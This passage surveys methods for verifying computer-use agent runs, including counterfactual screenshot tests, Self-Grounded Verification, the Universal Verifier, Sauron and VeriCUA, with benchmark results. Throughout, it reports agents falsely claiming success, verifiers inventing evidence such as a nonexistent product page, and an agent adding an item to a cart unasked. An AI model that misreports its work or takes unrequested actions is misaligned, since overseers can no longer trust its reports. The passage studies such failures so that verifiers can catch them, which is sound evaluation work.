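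Research on questions about single photographs has produced tests that check explanations as well as answers. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) use an image editor to change a detail that the model's explanation cites, then ask the model the question again. The model passes only if its new answer fits the edited picture and its new explanation reflects the change. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) adds a rule that if the answer stays the same, the explanation must shift to evidence that is still in the picture. Likewise, a verifier could approve the kettle run after its confirmation page was removed if it cited the order history instead.

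*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to thousands of photographs and eight open models. An editor removes one object, such as a backpack, and the test measures how far the model's answer probabilities shift and whether its explanations mention the object. If explanations tracked the evidence well, they would mention the object more often when removing it caused a larger shift. On the two datasets, the correlations averaged only 0.20 and 0.13 when the model reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when it answered first and explained afterwards.

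None of these studies removes the decisive screenshot from a web or desktop run and then examines the verifier's reasons. The screenshot test in the table above is therefore a proposal, with no published results for verifiers of this kind.

### Removing the agent's commentary

Sun, Cheng and colleagues did test removing the agent's reasoning, but again they compared only verdicts. Dropping the reasoning while keeping the actions changed 11.6% of verdicts, slightly more than rerunning the judge did, and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on average. Dropping the actions as well changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points.

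A list of actions is legitimate evidence, and on websites the text that an agent typed may not appear in the last few screenshots, so the larger effect doesn't show that judges are gullible. To test whether the agent's claims influence a verifier, a tester should remove only the claims. Averages over all runs can also hide the effect of the claims, since removing a true statement may deprive the judge of useful information while removing a false one can prevent an error. Separate results for failed runs in which the agent claimed success would show how many wrong approvals depend on that claim.

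### Unnatural runs and uncertain causes

Inserted faults can be easier to spot than real ones. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunds the full order price, but its reply gives the smaller, correct amount. When the Qwen model acted as the agent, it always stated the amount it had refunded. The mismatch in the faulty runs gave the step-checking judge an extra clue, although the judge also caught all 25 skipped eligibility checks that had no such mismatch.

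Real agents also make mistakes that the fault program never produces. The rule-based checker found faults in 13 of the Qwen agent's 60 runs, all of them early stops. The model told to check each step caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 inserted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the case. The inserted stops all ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request, which is much easier to recognise. A test set therefore needs some real failures alongside the inserted ones.

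Editing an image can leave traces that affect the model. To measure this, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* includes a control in which the editor processes a photograph without removing anything. When one model reasoned before answering, the control changed 8.0% of its answers, compared with 13.8% when the editor removed an object. A tester who replaces a confirmation page should also put an unchanged page through the same editing software.

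Removing images can also affect a model for reasons unrelated to the evidence they contain. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents through behavioural experiments, removed the agents' screenshots, leaving only the page text. Scores fell by 31% to 53% on all four tasks, including two whose content was already text. The agents probably used the screenshots to navigate the page. Verifiers have a different job, but this result is another reason to include a control that removes an irrelevant screenshot.

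Even in a well-controlled test, a changed verdict does not prove that the stated reason caused the original one. Suppose a verifier accepts a run, citing the order number on the confirmation page, then rejects the run when that page is removed. It may have relied on the order number, on a green tick beside it, or on the page's general appearance. Editing only the order number would narrow this down, but the verifier could still have used the number in a way its rationale does not describe. These tests show how changes in the input affect a verifier's output, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

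In Mohammadi's results, the step-checking judge correctly flagged 257 faulty runs but named the wrong type of fault in 74 of them. Some of these errors are understandable, since requesting the policy for an invented product is also a useless call. The small Llama judge flagged nearly every run regardless of its content, yet it named the exact faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. Its explanations depended on the inserted faults even though its verdicts did not, so a tester has to score verdicts and explanations separately.

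## Having the verifier state its expectations before it reviews the run

The verifier that approved the deodorant run had every action and screenshot, but it overlooked that the agent never compared prices or checked out. When a model describes in advance how to buy the cheapest deodorant in a shop, it lists both steps. Andrade and colleagues designed Self-Grounded Verification (SGV) to get verifiers to apply this knowledge. The verifier first describes how such a task usually goes, without seeing the run, and then uses that description to judge the run.

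### Two calls to the same model

The first call gives the model the user's task, any images that come with it, and the opening screenshot, but none of the agent's actions or later screenshots. The prompt asks how people typically do tasks like this on the web or on a computer.

The second call uses the standard verifier's prompt, with the description from the first call added under the heading "General web knowledge". The model also receives the full run and the criteria for success, partial success and failure. The instructions warn that the description may contain noise or irrelevant material and tell the model to use it selectively.

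Let $q$ be the task, $s_0$ the opening screenshot, $\tau$ the whole trajectory, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ the instructions for the two calls. The model samples its expectations $k$ and then its response $y$, which contains the rationale and the verdict:

$$k \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, s_0, C_1) \qquad\qquad y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, \tau, C_2, k)$$

An ordinary verifier samples $y$ from $P(\,\cdot \mid q, \tau, C_2)$, without conditioning on $k$. In SGV, the expectations can't depend on anything the agent did, because the first distribution is not conditioned on $\tau$.

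Andrade and colleagues hypothesize that a model with the run in its context tends to describe a procedure that matches the run. For the deodorant task, it might write that a shopper searches for the product and adds it to the cart, and the agent would then meet that description perfectly. Without the run, they suggest, the model draws more freely on its knowledge of shopping, so its description can serve as an impartial reference. Their ablations test this hypothesis in part.

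### The deodorant task, step by step

The first call listed seven steps for buying the cheapest deodorant with "killer" on the packaging. The table compares six of them with the run and with the rationale from the second call, leaving out the optional step of opening the product page for more detail.

| Expected step | Did the agent do it? | Does the rationale mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the deodorant category | No | No |
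| Search for "deodorant killer" | Yes | Yes |
| Filter the results and sort them by price | No | Yes, it notes that the agent did not sort |
| Check the packaging for the word | No sign of it | Yes, it notes the missing check |
| Add the product to the cart | Yes | Yes |
| Check out | No | No |

The verifier rejected the run but did not mention the missing checkout, the last item on its own list. SGV likewise rejected the red blanket run because the agent had not opened the category, filtered for red or sorted by price, but left out that the agent never placed the order.

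The expectations evidently prompt the model to look for missing steps, but the second call doesn't make it go through the list item by item. Andrade and colleagues report that some models do better when explicitly told to compare the run with the expectations, although a general instruction to reason step by step is usually enough.

### How much it helps

Andrade and colleagues report gains of up to 25 points in the true negative rate (TNR) and 14 points in accuracy, both with GPT-4.1 Mini. The table shows results for a selection of verifiers, pooled over VisualWebArena and OSWorld. Each cell gives the figure without SGV, then with it.

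| Verifier | Accuracy | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55 → 65% | 96 → 90% | 34 → 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60 → 74% | 96 → 92% | 40 → 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60 → 65% | 92 → 89% | 44 → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 → 80% | 94 → 88% | 55 → 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 → 81% | 90 → 87% | 64 → 78% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 81 → 86% | 86 → 85% | 78 → 87% |

Every verifier, including the reasoning models, caught more failures with SGV. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a TNR of 71% with SGV and no thinking, compared with 55% with thinking and no SGV. Adding thinking to SGV didn't help there (70%), but on OSWorld it raised the SGV verifier's TNR from 81% to 86%.

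A verifier can raise its TNR just by rejecting more runs, and the true positive rate (TPR) fell for all six models in the table. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also became better at telling successes from failures. When Andrade and colleagues asked it for a confidence score, the chance that a random success scored above a random failure (counting ties as half) rose from 65% to 74%. A stricter cut-off could not produce that change, because moving the cut-off does not reorder the scores.

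On a third of the VisualWebArena tasks, a single SGV verdict with no labelled examples reached a TPR of 84% and a TNR of 71%. The calibration method based on eight verdicts per run reached 77% and 68%.

Most of these results rely on the benchmarks' oracles, but one check used human labels. On the VisualWebArena runs in AgentRewardBench, SGV raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision from 73% to 80%. Andrade and colleagues give no TPR for this test, so we can't tell how many more successful runs the verifier rejected.

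### Why the split matters

The ablation on VisualWebArena starts from the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash verifier and adds the parts of SGV one at a time.

| Version | Accuracy | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard verifier | 65% | 90% | 47% |
| Expectations and verdict in one call | 66% | 90% | 49% |
| Two calls, using the verifier's own system prompt for both | 74% | 85% | 67% |
| Two calls, with a separate prompt for the first | 76% | 84% | 71% |

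Asking the verifier for its expectations in the same call as the review barely helps. Asking for them in a separate, earlier call raises the true negative rate (TNR) by 18 points, and writing a prompt specifically for that first call adds another four. Someone with an existing verifier can therefore get most of the benefit without writing a new system prompt.

However, the split both moves the expectations into a separate call and hides the run from the model while it writes them. The ablation doesn't test a separate first call that includes the run, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from hiding the run.

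Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, come closer to isolating that factor, though their judges work on text alone. Each judge checks one value in an agent's call to a software tool, such as the vehicle ID in a car rental request. In their method, DeRef, a separate model reads the full history and writes down the value it expects, without seeing the value the agent proposed. When the researchers let this model see the proposed value, it named a wrong proposal as the expected value up to six times as often. The judges' overall scores rose on one benchmark and fell on two. Hiding the answer under review seems to prevent copying, but it may not improve every verdict.

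DeRef hides less than SGV does because a judge can work out from general knowledge that buying something involves a checkout, but it can't work out a particular vehicle ID that way. When Ma and colleagues had judges write their own reference from a shortened history, a measure of how well scores separate right values from wrong ones rose by at most three points. SGV likewise suits requirements that someone could state before the run begins, but it can't supply a fact that appears only on a later screen.

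### Weaker, noisier and more varied expectations

Andrade and colleagues also changed the source of the expectations while keeping Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier on VisualWebArena.

| Source of the expectations | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 47% |
| The verifier's own model | 84% | 71% |
| The same model, with random noise added to its text | 81% | 68% |
| The same model, with web search | 84% | 65% |
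| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model | 82% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 70% |
| Three samples from the verifier's own model | 87% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 together | 82% | 76% |

When a single model writes the expectations, it makes little difference which model is used. GPT-5 is a much better verifier than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the expectations it wrote were no more useful. The expectations were probably adequate already, which would mean most of the remaining errors arise in the second call. Combining expectations from three model families raised the TNR by five points and lowered the TPR by two, perhaps because each model mentions some requirements the others leave out.

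SGV does not make a weak verifier reliable, though. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged runs by an agent built on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, SGV raised the verifier's TNR from 28% to 42%, but the verifier still approved more than half of the failed runs.

The noise test is reassuring about stray text, but a plausible mistake could do more damage. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct value in a reference with a wrong one and leaving the rest unchanged. On the two benchmarks where the wrong values came from real models, the four judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58.

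Other work on text finds the same dependence. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had judges use their own answers to exam questions as references. On one multiple-choice benchmark, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions. Lin, Wei and colleagues warn that a judge with a wrong answer of its own may penalise a correct one. *Cliff* (2026), a method for training models on their first reasoning mistake, avoids this problem by using a reference solution only after an automatic verifier has confirmed it, but no equivalent check exists for a description of how people usually shop.

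### Expectations are not evidence

In the method's name, "self-grounded" means based on the model's own expectations, not on the screenshots. The model writes these expectations before it sees any of the agent's work, so they can't support a claim about what the agent did.

Stating expectations first can help with rationales that are true but incomplete, because a written list of expected steps makes an omission easier to notice. This is how SGV caught the missing price comparison in the red blanket run.

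SGV has no step that checks whether the verifier's reasons are true. If the expectations include sorting by price, the second call could state that "the agent sorted the results by price" even though the agent never touched the sort menu, and SGV would not catch the error. The prompt tells the model to give the screenshots the most weight, but the standard verifier had the same instruction when it invented a product page in the Black Friday run.

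The printed examples suggest that SGV can improve the reasons as well as the verdicts. In the canvas print run, the standard verifier claimed that the agent had verified the requirements at every step. With SGV, the model gave an accurate account of the run, acknowledging the completed order but writing that it was unclear whether the print came from the right category or was the cheapest one there.

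Andrade and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Fewer false approvals probably mean that the verifier invents fewer successes, but anyone who needs reliable reasons still has to check them against the run.

### When the verifier is too strict

The canvas print verdict counts as an error because the oracle passes the run and SGV rejects it, which lowers the TPR. Andrade and colleagues attribute some of the fall in TPR to lenient oracles, which accept a purchase of the first search result if it happens to be the right product. A person would see that buying the first result won't work reliably on other tasks. Andrade and colleagues also acknowledge that SGV is sometimes too strict.

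Whether the oracle is too lenient depends on what the verdict is for. If the print was in fact the cheapest, a verdict on the outcome should be success because the user got what they asked for, but a verdict on how well the agent worked should be lower. SGV mixes the two, since it prompts the verifier to judge task completion while its expectations describe a procedure. The fairest answer would be that the run doesn't show whether the print was the cheapest, but the scale has no label for that.

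The reply is plausible for this example, but Andrade and colleagues don't count how many of the extra rejections have the same explanation. On the VisualWebArena runs with human labels, their repaired oracles passed none of the runs that people had marked as failures. That is some evidence against widespread leniency, although weaker agents produced those runs and may have made fewer lucky purchases.

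SGV rejected a valid shortcut in the red boat task, where the agent answered from the first result in the category. Andrade and colleagues report on their project page that SGV's feedback was to search for the boat and verify the details. The agent searched and gave the same answer, which SGV rejected again because the agent had not opened the listing. SGV accepted the answer only after the agent opened the listing and answered a third time. The first objection was reasonable, since the agent hadn't confirmed that this was the most recently listed red boat, but the second was not, because the listing page could only repeat a figure already on the screen.

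In another case, the verifier's strictness turned a success into a failure. The user's request allowed either Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent's first answer was correct. But the verifier demanded the cheapest option across both states, a requirement the user never set. The agent could not get back to the Ohio results and ran out of steps. Most wrongly rejected runs in the live tests still ended in success.

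SGV rejects some shortcuts partly because its first call prompts the verifier to describe a usual route. The evidence lists that Nam and colleagues wrote for EVIDENT instead contain facts that the agent must have seen, whichever way it reached them. SGV might reject fewer shortcuts if its first call prompted for such facts, but Andrade and colleagues did not test this.

Whether the extra strictness is worthwhile depends on how often the agent succeeds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 910 VisualWebArena runs, SGV caught about 116 more failures and wrongly rejected about 26 more successes. If the TNR rises by 24 points and the TPR falls by 6, the change in accuracy for an agent with success rate $SR$ is

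$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = 24\,(1 - SR) - 6\,SR$$

This is zero at a success rate of 80%. Above that, SGV would make the verifier less accurate overall, assuming the two changes stayed the same. SGV might still be the better choice where a false approval does more harm than a false rejection.

### Errors that expectations cannot fix

Even with SGV, GPT-5 approved 19% of the failed VisualWebArena runs and 8% of the failed OSWorld runs. Many of the remaining errors seem to come from perception, as in the run where the verifier miscounted the objects in an image. The verifier can learn from a description of the usual procedure that the task requires counting, but not how many objects there are.

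In the red keys run, SGV caught the missing step (the agent never submitted its comment) but not the miscount or the misplaced comment, which could only be detected by reading the screen accurately. Andrade and colleagues suggest adding specialist vision models for tasks such as counting objects and recognising buttons.

The newer judges that Nam and colleagues tested were still weak at perception. Two of the three agreed with people less often on English tasks than on Korean ones, and the English visual tasks required them to judge icons, layout and images.

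## Making the verifier cite evidence for each finding

Unlike SGV, three designs from 2026 require the verifier to attach evidence to its findings. The Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues, matches each requirement of the task with the screenshots most relevant to it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, which rejects a claim if the cited source does not support it. The verifier in *VeriCUA* can read an application's files and databases after the run ends.

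### The Universal Verifier, stage by stage

The Universal Verifier starts by writing a rubric, a list of criteria each worth some points. In one run, the user asked the agent to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The rubric had three criteria: identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the step that needs the user's permission.

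The model writes the rubric from the task alone, just as SGV writes its expectations. In early versions, a single call wrote the rubric and scored the run against it, and the model tended to pick criteria that fitted what the agent had done. Models also add requirements that the user never set. One user wanted a live music event in Nashville and some songs by its performers, but an early rubric also included criteria for ticket information, an event link and Spotify links. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. An improved rubric dropped those three criteria, and the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

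Next, a model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. In the face wash run, one screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria, while the last screenshot scored 10 for the purchase. The verifier keeps the few highest-rated screenshots for each criterion, breaking ties in favor of later ones. A screen that appears briefly in the middle of a long run can therefore reach the judge.

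The evidence analysis then goes through the screenshots selected for each criterion and extracts what each one shows about that criterion. In the face wash run, the screenshots showed that the agent had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron", so the agent lost a point.

The verifier then checks whether the rubric's assumptions hold. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, one user asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or to be told if there were no such flights. The seat-price criterion counts only if the screenshots show such a flight. Another call, the "reality check", compares the rubric's other assumptions with the screenshots and notes any differences for the final scoring.

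The last scoring step uses the screenshots, but the verifier has already scored the rubric once from the agent's action history alone. Rosset and colleagues score it twice because a model with the screenshots may use them to fill in support for a claim that the agent made without any basis. A gap between the two scores marks a claim that needs a closer look. The process score is

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\text{points earned on criteria that apply}}{\text{points available on criteria that apply}}$$

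The AirAsia agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for checking that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for the seat price, so its score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the seat criterion would not have counted and the same work would have scored 9/9.

The verifier then uses separate calls to look for side effects the user did not ask for, judge the outcome and locate the failures. In one run, the user only wanted to compare delivery options for a car part, but the agent added the part to the cart.

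### Agreement with people on CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of human-labelled web runs by Fara-7B, a small computer-use model. The labels cover both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 runs (the internal set). Outside annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two annotators per run.

The main measure is Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects agreement for chance:

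$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels at random in the same proportions. On the Browserbase runs, the Universal Verifier matched the human outcome labels 88% of the time. Most of those runs failed, so chance agreement would be about 71%, and $\kappa$ is only 0.58.

The table compares its outcome verdicts on the internal set with those of two earlier judges, the WebVoyager evaluator and WebJudge. WebJudge picks the screenshots most relevant to the task and reads them with the action history. The false positive rate is 1 − TNR.

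| Model | Judge | $\kappa$ | TPR | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 0.31 | 76% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 0.53 | 88% | 36% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 0.44 | 67% | 22% |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 0.59 | 75% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 0.43 | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 0.33 | 43% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 68% | 1% |

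In the paper's main comparison, the Universal Verifier approves 1% of failures, compared with 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge, but those two judges ran on older models. Much of the difference comes from GPT-5.2, which makes every judge stricter. The paper concludes that the advantage comes from the architecture and not the model, which seems too strong because the Universal Verifier approves 36% of failures when it runs on GPT-4o. Still, the pipeline clearly helps, since it accepts more successes and approves fewer failures in every like-for-like comparison.

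The 1% should also be read with some caution, because Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier on these same 140 runs, over 32 rounds of experiments. The published rates imply that only 59 of the runs failed. In one test the verifier approved none of those 59, which is compatible with a true approval rate of up to about 6% for failed runs.

On the Browserbase runs, which come from a different benchmark, the Universal Verifier approved 8% of failed runs. WebVoyager approved 60% with its original model and 28% with GPT-5.2, while WebJudge approved 40% with its original model and 26% with GPT-5.2. On both sets, the Universal Verifier rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

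None of these tests removes only the screenshot matching, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from tying criteria to evidence. Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that better rubrics alone produced about half of the gain in $\kappa$.

### What annotators did with the explanations

The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice. They first saw the task, the unscored rubric and the run. Then they saw the verifier's verdict and scores, and could change their minds.

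Annotators changed 34 outcome labels, or 16.6%. In 31 of those cases, the annotator had passed the run and then accepted the verifier's verdict that it had failed. Only one change went against the verifier's verdict.

One annotator described several of these changes. A user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The agent applied the right filters and sorted by price, so the annotator trusted the result until the verifier cited a cheaper listing visible on the page. In another run, the agent found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In a third, the agent ticked a "weekly" filter on one cleaning site, then recommended a cleaner from a different source without evidence that this cleaner offered weekly visits.

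These are real errors, and each explanation named something the annotator could check. But annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation, and the study can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require showing some annotators a well-written explanation for a wrong verdict and counting how many accepted it.

This affects the main results because the $\kappa$ of 0.58 on Browserbase was computed against the revised labels. Against the labels people gave before seeing the verifier's output, $\kappa$ was 0.39 and the verifier accepted only 38% of successes. Two annotators working independently had a $\kappa$ of 0.57 with each other. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other holds for the raw percentages (79% and 80%), but it holds for $\kappa$ only after people have read the verifier's reasons. The revised labels probably also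 make WebVoyager and WebJudge look worse than independent labels would.

### Checking each citation against its source

Sauron reviews text, including the agent's tool calls and their results (the trace), the files and data left at the end, and the agent's reply. It doesn't read screenshots of websites, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a multimodal verifier would do. But its method for handling citations is the most thorough of the three.

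A model called the investigator searches the trace and the final data with queries that each return a limited amount of text. When it finds something relevant, it submits a claim, the type of evidence and the exact location of the source. Sauron then fetches the material at that location. If the claim is exact, such as "the stored savings goal is $20,000", ordinary code compares the values. Otherwise, a separate model call, the faithfulness checker, receives only the claim and the cited passage and decides whether the passage fully supports the claim. Sauron returns rejected claims to the investigator with a reason. The investigator can propose a verdict only by citing claims that passed, and Sauron then checks that those claims are enough to support the verdict.

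In one example, the user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies that it has done so. One criterion requires the report's Amazon total to match the account data. The investigator finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent retrieved, cites both, and marks the criterion as unmet. If the investigator claims that the agent emailed the report but cites a source that Sauron can't retrieve, the claim fails.

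Under Sauron's instructions, the investigator uses the trace as evidence about the agent's process, but only as a source of leads about its results. If the agent writes that it saved a file, the investigator knows where to look, but only the file can prove the claim. To support a claim about a calculated figure, the investigator can run a short program on the file and cite the program's recorded output.

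Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal assistant built on Claude Opus 4.8, with human labels for 2,586 criteria. They report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of criteria marked unmet that were unmet, and $R$ is the share of unmet criteria that the verifier marked unmet. All the verifiers below ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cost is the total for all 100 runs.

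| Verifier | What it can inspect | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final data and trace | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final data | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the data | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | The agent's reply | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final data and trace | 0.52 | $235 |

They also ran a paired test like Mohammadi's, with 637 pairs and 13 kinds of inserted fault. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones, for a paired discrimination of +0.95. Autorubric and Gandalf reached +0.71 and +0.67 when they also received the full trace. On pairs where the fault was an action that silently failed to change anything, Sauron scored +1.00 and Gandalf scored −0.10. Gandalf had both the trace and the final data for these pairs but evidently did not compare them.

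The inserted faults may suit Sauron, whose evidence types include missing tool calls, the order of events, and conflicts between trace and data. Its results are more modest on TRAIL, a benchmark of real agent errors. On TRAIL's 117 general-assistant runs, Sauron found 73% of the error locations, against 55% for the better of two other systems. It got both the location and the type of error right only 44% of the time on those runs, and 10% on TRAIL's 31 software runs.

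In an ablation on 860 criteria, removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the check on claims lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Finding the right evidence therefore contributed much more to correct verdicts than checking the citations did, at least with a strong model.

### Reading the application after the run

If the screenshots don't show the deciding fact, such as whether a note was saved, the verifier in *VeriCUA* can inspect the phone or computer itself after the agent finishes.

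The verifier first looks at which applications, folders and databases are available, then writes a rubric for the task. For each requirement, it chooses whether to inspect the screen, a file, a stored setting or a database. It has read-only access so that the check doesn't alter the result.

Every finding must cite a check that the verifier actually ran, and the surrounding software rejects any citation that doesn't match a recorded call. The software also labels the evidence. A file read counts as an observation of the result, but the agent's closing message counts only as a claim and can't prove that a requirement was met. On a live machine, one observation of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, but two separate checks must refute it before the verifier marks it as unmet. The verifier abstains if the evidence is inconclusive.

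One case from AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, shows what citing evidence adds. The task called for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. An ordinary judge passed the run after seeing only the final screenshot, which is poor evidence of how many clips were recorded. A second baseline, a model-written script with full access to the phone, also passed it.

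The rubric instructions in *VeriCUA* require exact counts, so "take one video" means exactly one new video. The verifier identifies new videos by comparing the phone's storage with a record made before the run. In one case, it found three new clips in the phone's media store and rejected the run. The generated script did not receive the earlier record. A script that only checked whether a video existed would have approved the run.

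All the verifiers in the next table ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmarks' own checkers provided the reference verdicts. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate. ScienceBoard consists of tasks in scientific software.

| Benchmark | Final-screenshot judge | Generated script | *VeriCUA* | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 70% / 15% | 85% / 17% | 88% / 8% | 82% |
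| OSWorld | 75% / 28% | 78% / 26% | 71% / 14% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 60% / 25% | 73% / 22% | 60% / 5% | 70% |

These figures count an abstention as a rejection, which automatically lowers the false positive rate. The published numbers for OSWorld imply that the verifier abstained on about 79 of 361 runs, 42 of them successes, and wrongly rejected only about four successes outright. It approved about 17% of the failed runs on which it reached a verdict, still well below 28%, although the runs it abstained on were probably harder. The screenshot judge is also a weak baseline, because it answers in one word from a single image.

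A comparison within the same verifier is more convincing. When the verifier could only inspect the screen, it decided 45% of the AndroidWorld runs and approved 58% of the successful ones. With access to files and databases, it decided 82% of the runs and approved 88% of the successful ones, and false approvals did not increase. All the additional correct decisions relied on stored data.

### Letting other judges act in the environment

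*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with general-purpose models. The benchmark has 516 runs on 155 tasks covering web research, files and databases, and office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, it replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, so the judge could open the documents or query the database itself.

Tools raised the average F1 of GPT-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. Some of the largest gains were on office tasks. On spreadsheets, for example, GPT-5-mini's false positive rate fell from 37% to 9%. That fits the results on AndroidWorld, since a judge with tools can read a cell's contents directly instead of inferring them from a picture.

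Tools don't help every judge on every task. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 with tools. DeepSeek's F1 on deep web research improved with tools because it accepted many more of the correct answers, but its false positive rate also rose, from 21% to 36%. A stronger model can also make up for having no tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them, higher than GPT-5-mini with them.

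### Screenshots, live state and the number of calls

A verifier that must cite screenshots needs to see the relevant ones. Rosset and colleagues argue that sending every screenshot in one call makes the important one easy to miss, while sending only the last few may omit it. A phone recording in *VeriCUA* illustrates the second problem. The agent chose a park, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. Three simpler judges each worked from at most eight frames, and two of them passed the run.

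Selecting screenshots for each criterion deals with both problems in principle, but nobody has tested it in isolation. The closest evidence is from text, where Sanayei and colleagues gave Sauron the whole trace instead of letting it search. F1 rose by 0.01 and the cost tripled, so selection mainly saved money. Selection may matter more with images, since Wang, Gu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they shrank screenshots to fit more in.

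Access to the live state is useful when the task changes something the screen may not show, such as a file, a setting or an order. It requires an environment that the developer can freeze or restore, which rules out most ordinary websites. With only a recording, the gains in *VeriCUA* are much smaller. The paper's verifier was right on 87.2% of the OSReward runs, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the 284 hardest runs, the figures were 70.4% and 57.0%, but the gap shrinks to three percentage points if successes and failures count equally. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7% on those runs in a single call.

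A recording may also lack evidence for a requirement. On 23% of the WebArena recordings, the verifier in *VeriCUA* could not determine whether the task had succeeded and fell back on a verdict from a single call it had made at the start. An auditor should treat those verdicts as uncited.

Designs that cite evidence usually need many calls. The papers report their costs in different units:

| Design | Reported cost | Comparison |
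|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 64 calls for a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria | Not reported |
| Sauron | About $3 per run | $0.76 for Autorubric, which reads only the reply |
| *VeriCUA*, recordings from OSReward | 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per run | 33,000 to 35,000 for three simpler judges together |
| *VeriCUA*, live phone | 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run | 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for a generated script |

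The steps that Rosset and colleagues list add up to 64 calls, although they give the total as 65. Forty-seven of the 64 calls only rate screenshots for relevance, which a smaller model can do in parallel.

The live check used about a ninth as many tokens as the check on recordings. The tasks differ, but querying a database takes much less work than searching through dozens of images. When most recordings are easy to judge, it is probably better to call a strong model once and reserve the longer procedure for hard runs or for verdicts that someone will need to audit.

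### When the citation does not support the claim

In all these designs, a verifier can still cite real evidence that does not support its claim. For example, it might write "the agent bought the kettle" and cite a screenshot of the cart. The rationale is as wrong as it would be without the citation, but it looks more trustworthy.

The Universal Verifier reduces this risk by extracting evidence from each screenshot for one criterion at a time, and by comparing the scores with and without screenshots. It can also repeat the final scoring and outcome steps, then take the median process score and the majority outcome. But no separate step checks the finished justification against the screenshots, so a misreading can pass through every stage.

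*VeriCUA* guarantees that the cited check took place and that its type is correct, so the verifier can't present the agent's message as a file read. Code settles some requirements by comparing values, but for others a model interprets the observation and may be wrong. Requiring two refutations protects a successful run against a single misreading, but on a live machine one mistaken confirmation is enough to mark a requirement as met.

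Sauron tests the objection directly with its faithfulness checker. It also has a rule for claims about a whole set. If a criterion contains a word like "all" or "every", the evidence must cover every item. When the investigator handles eight or more criteria together, a separate call checks that the evidence does so. A multimodal verifier could apply the same rule to claims such as "the cheapest kettle".

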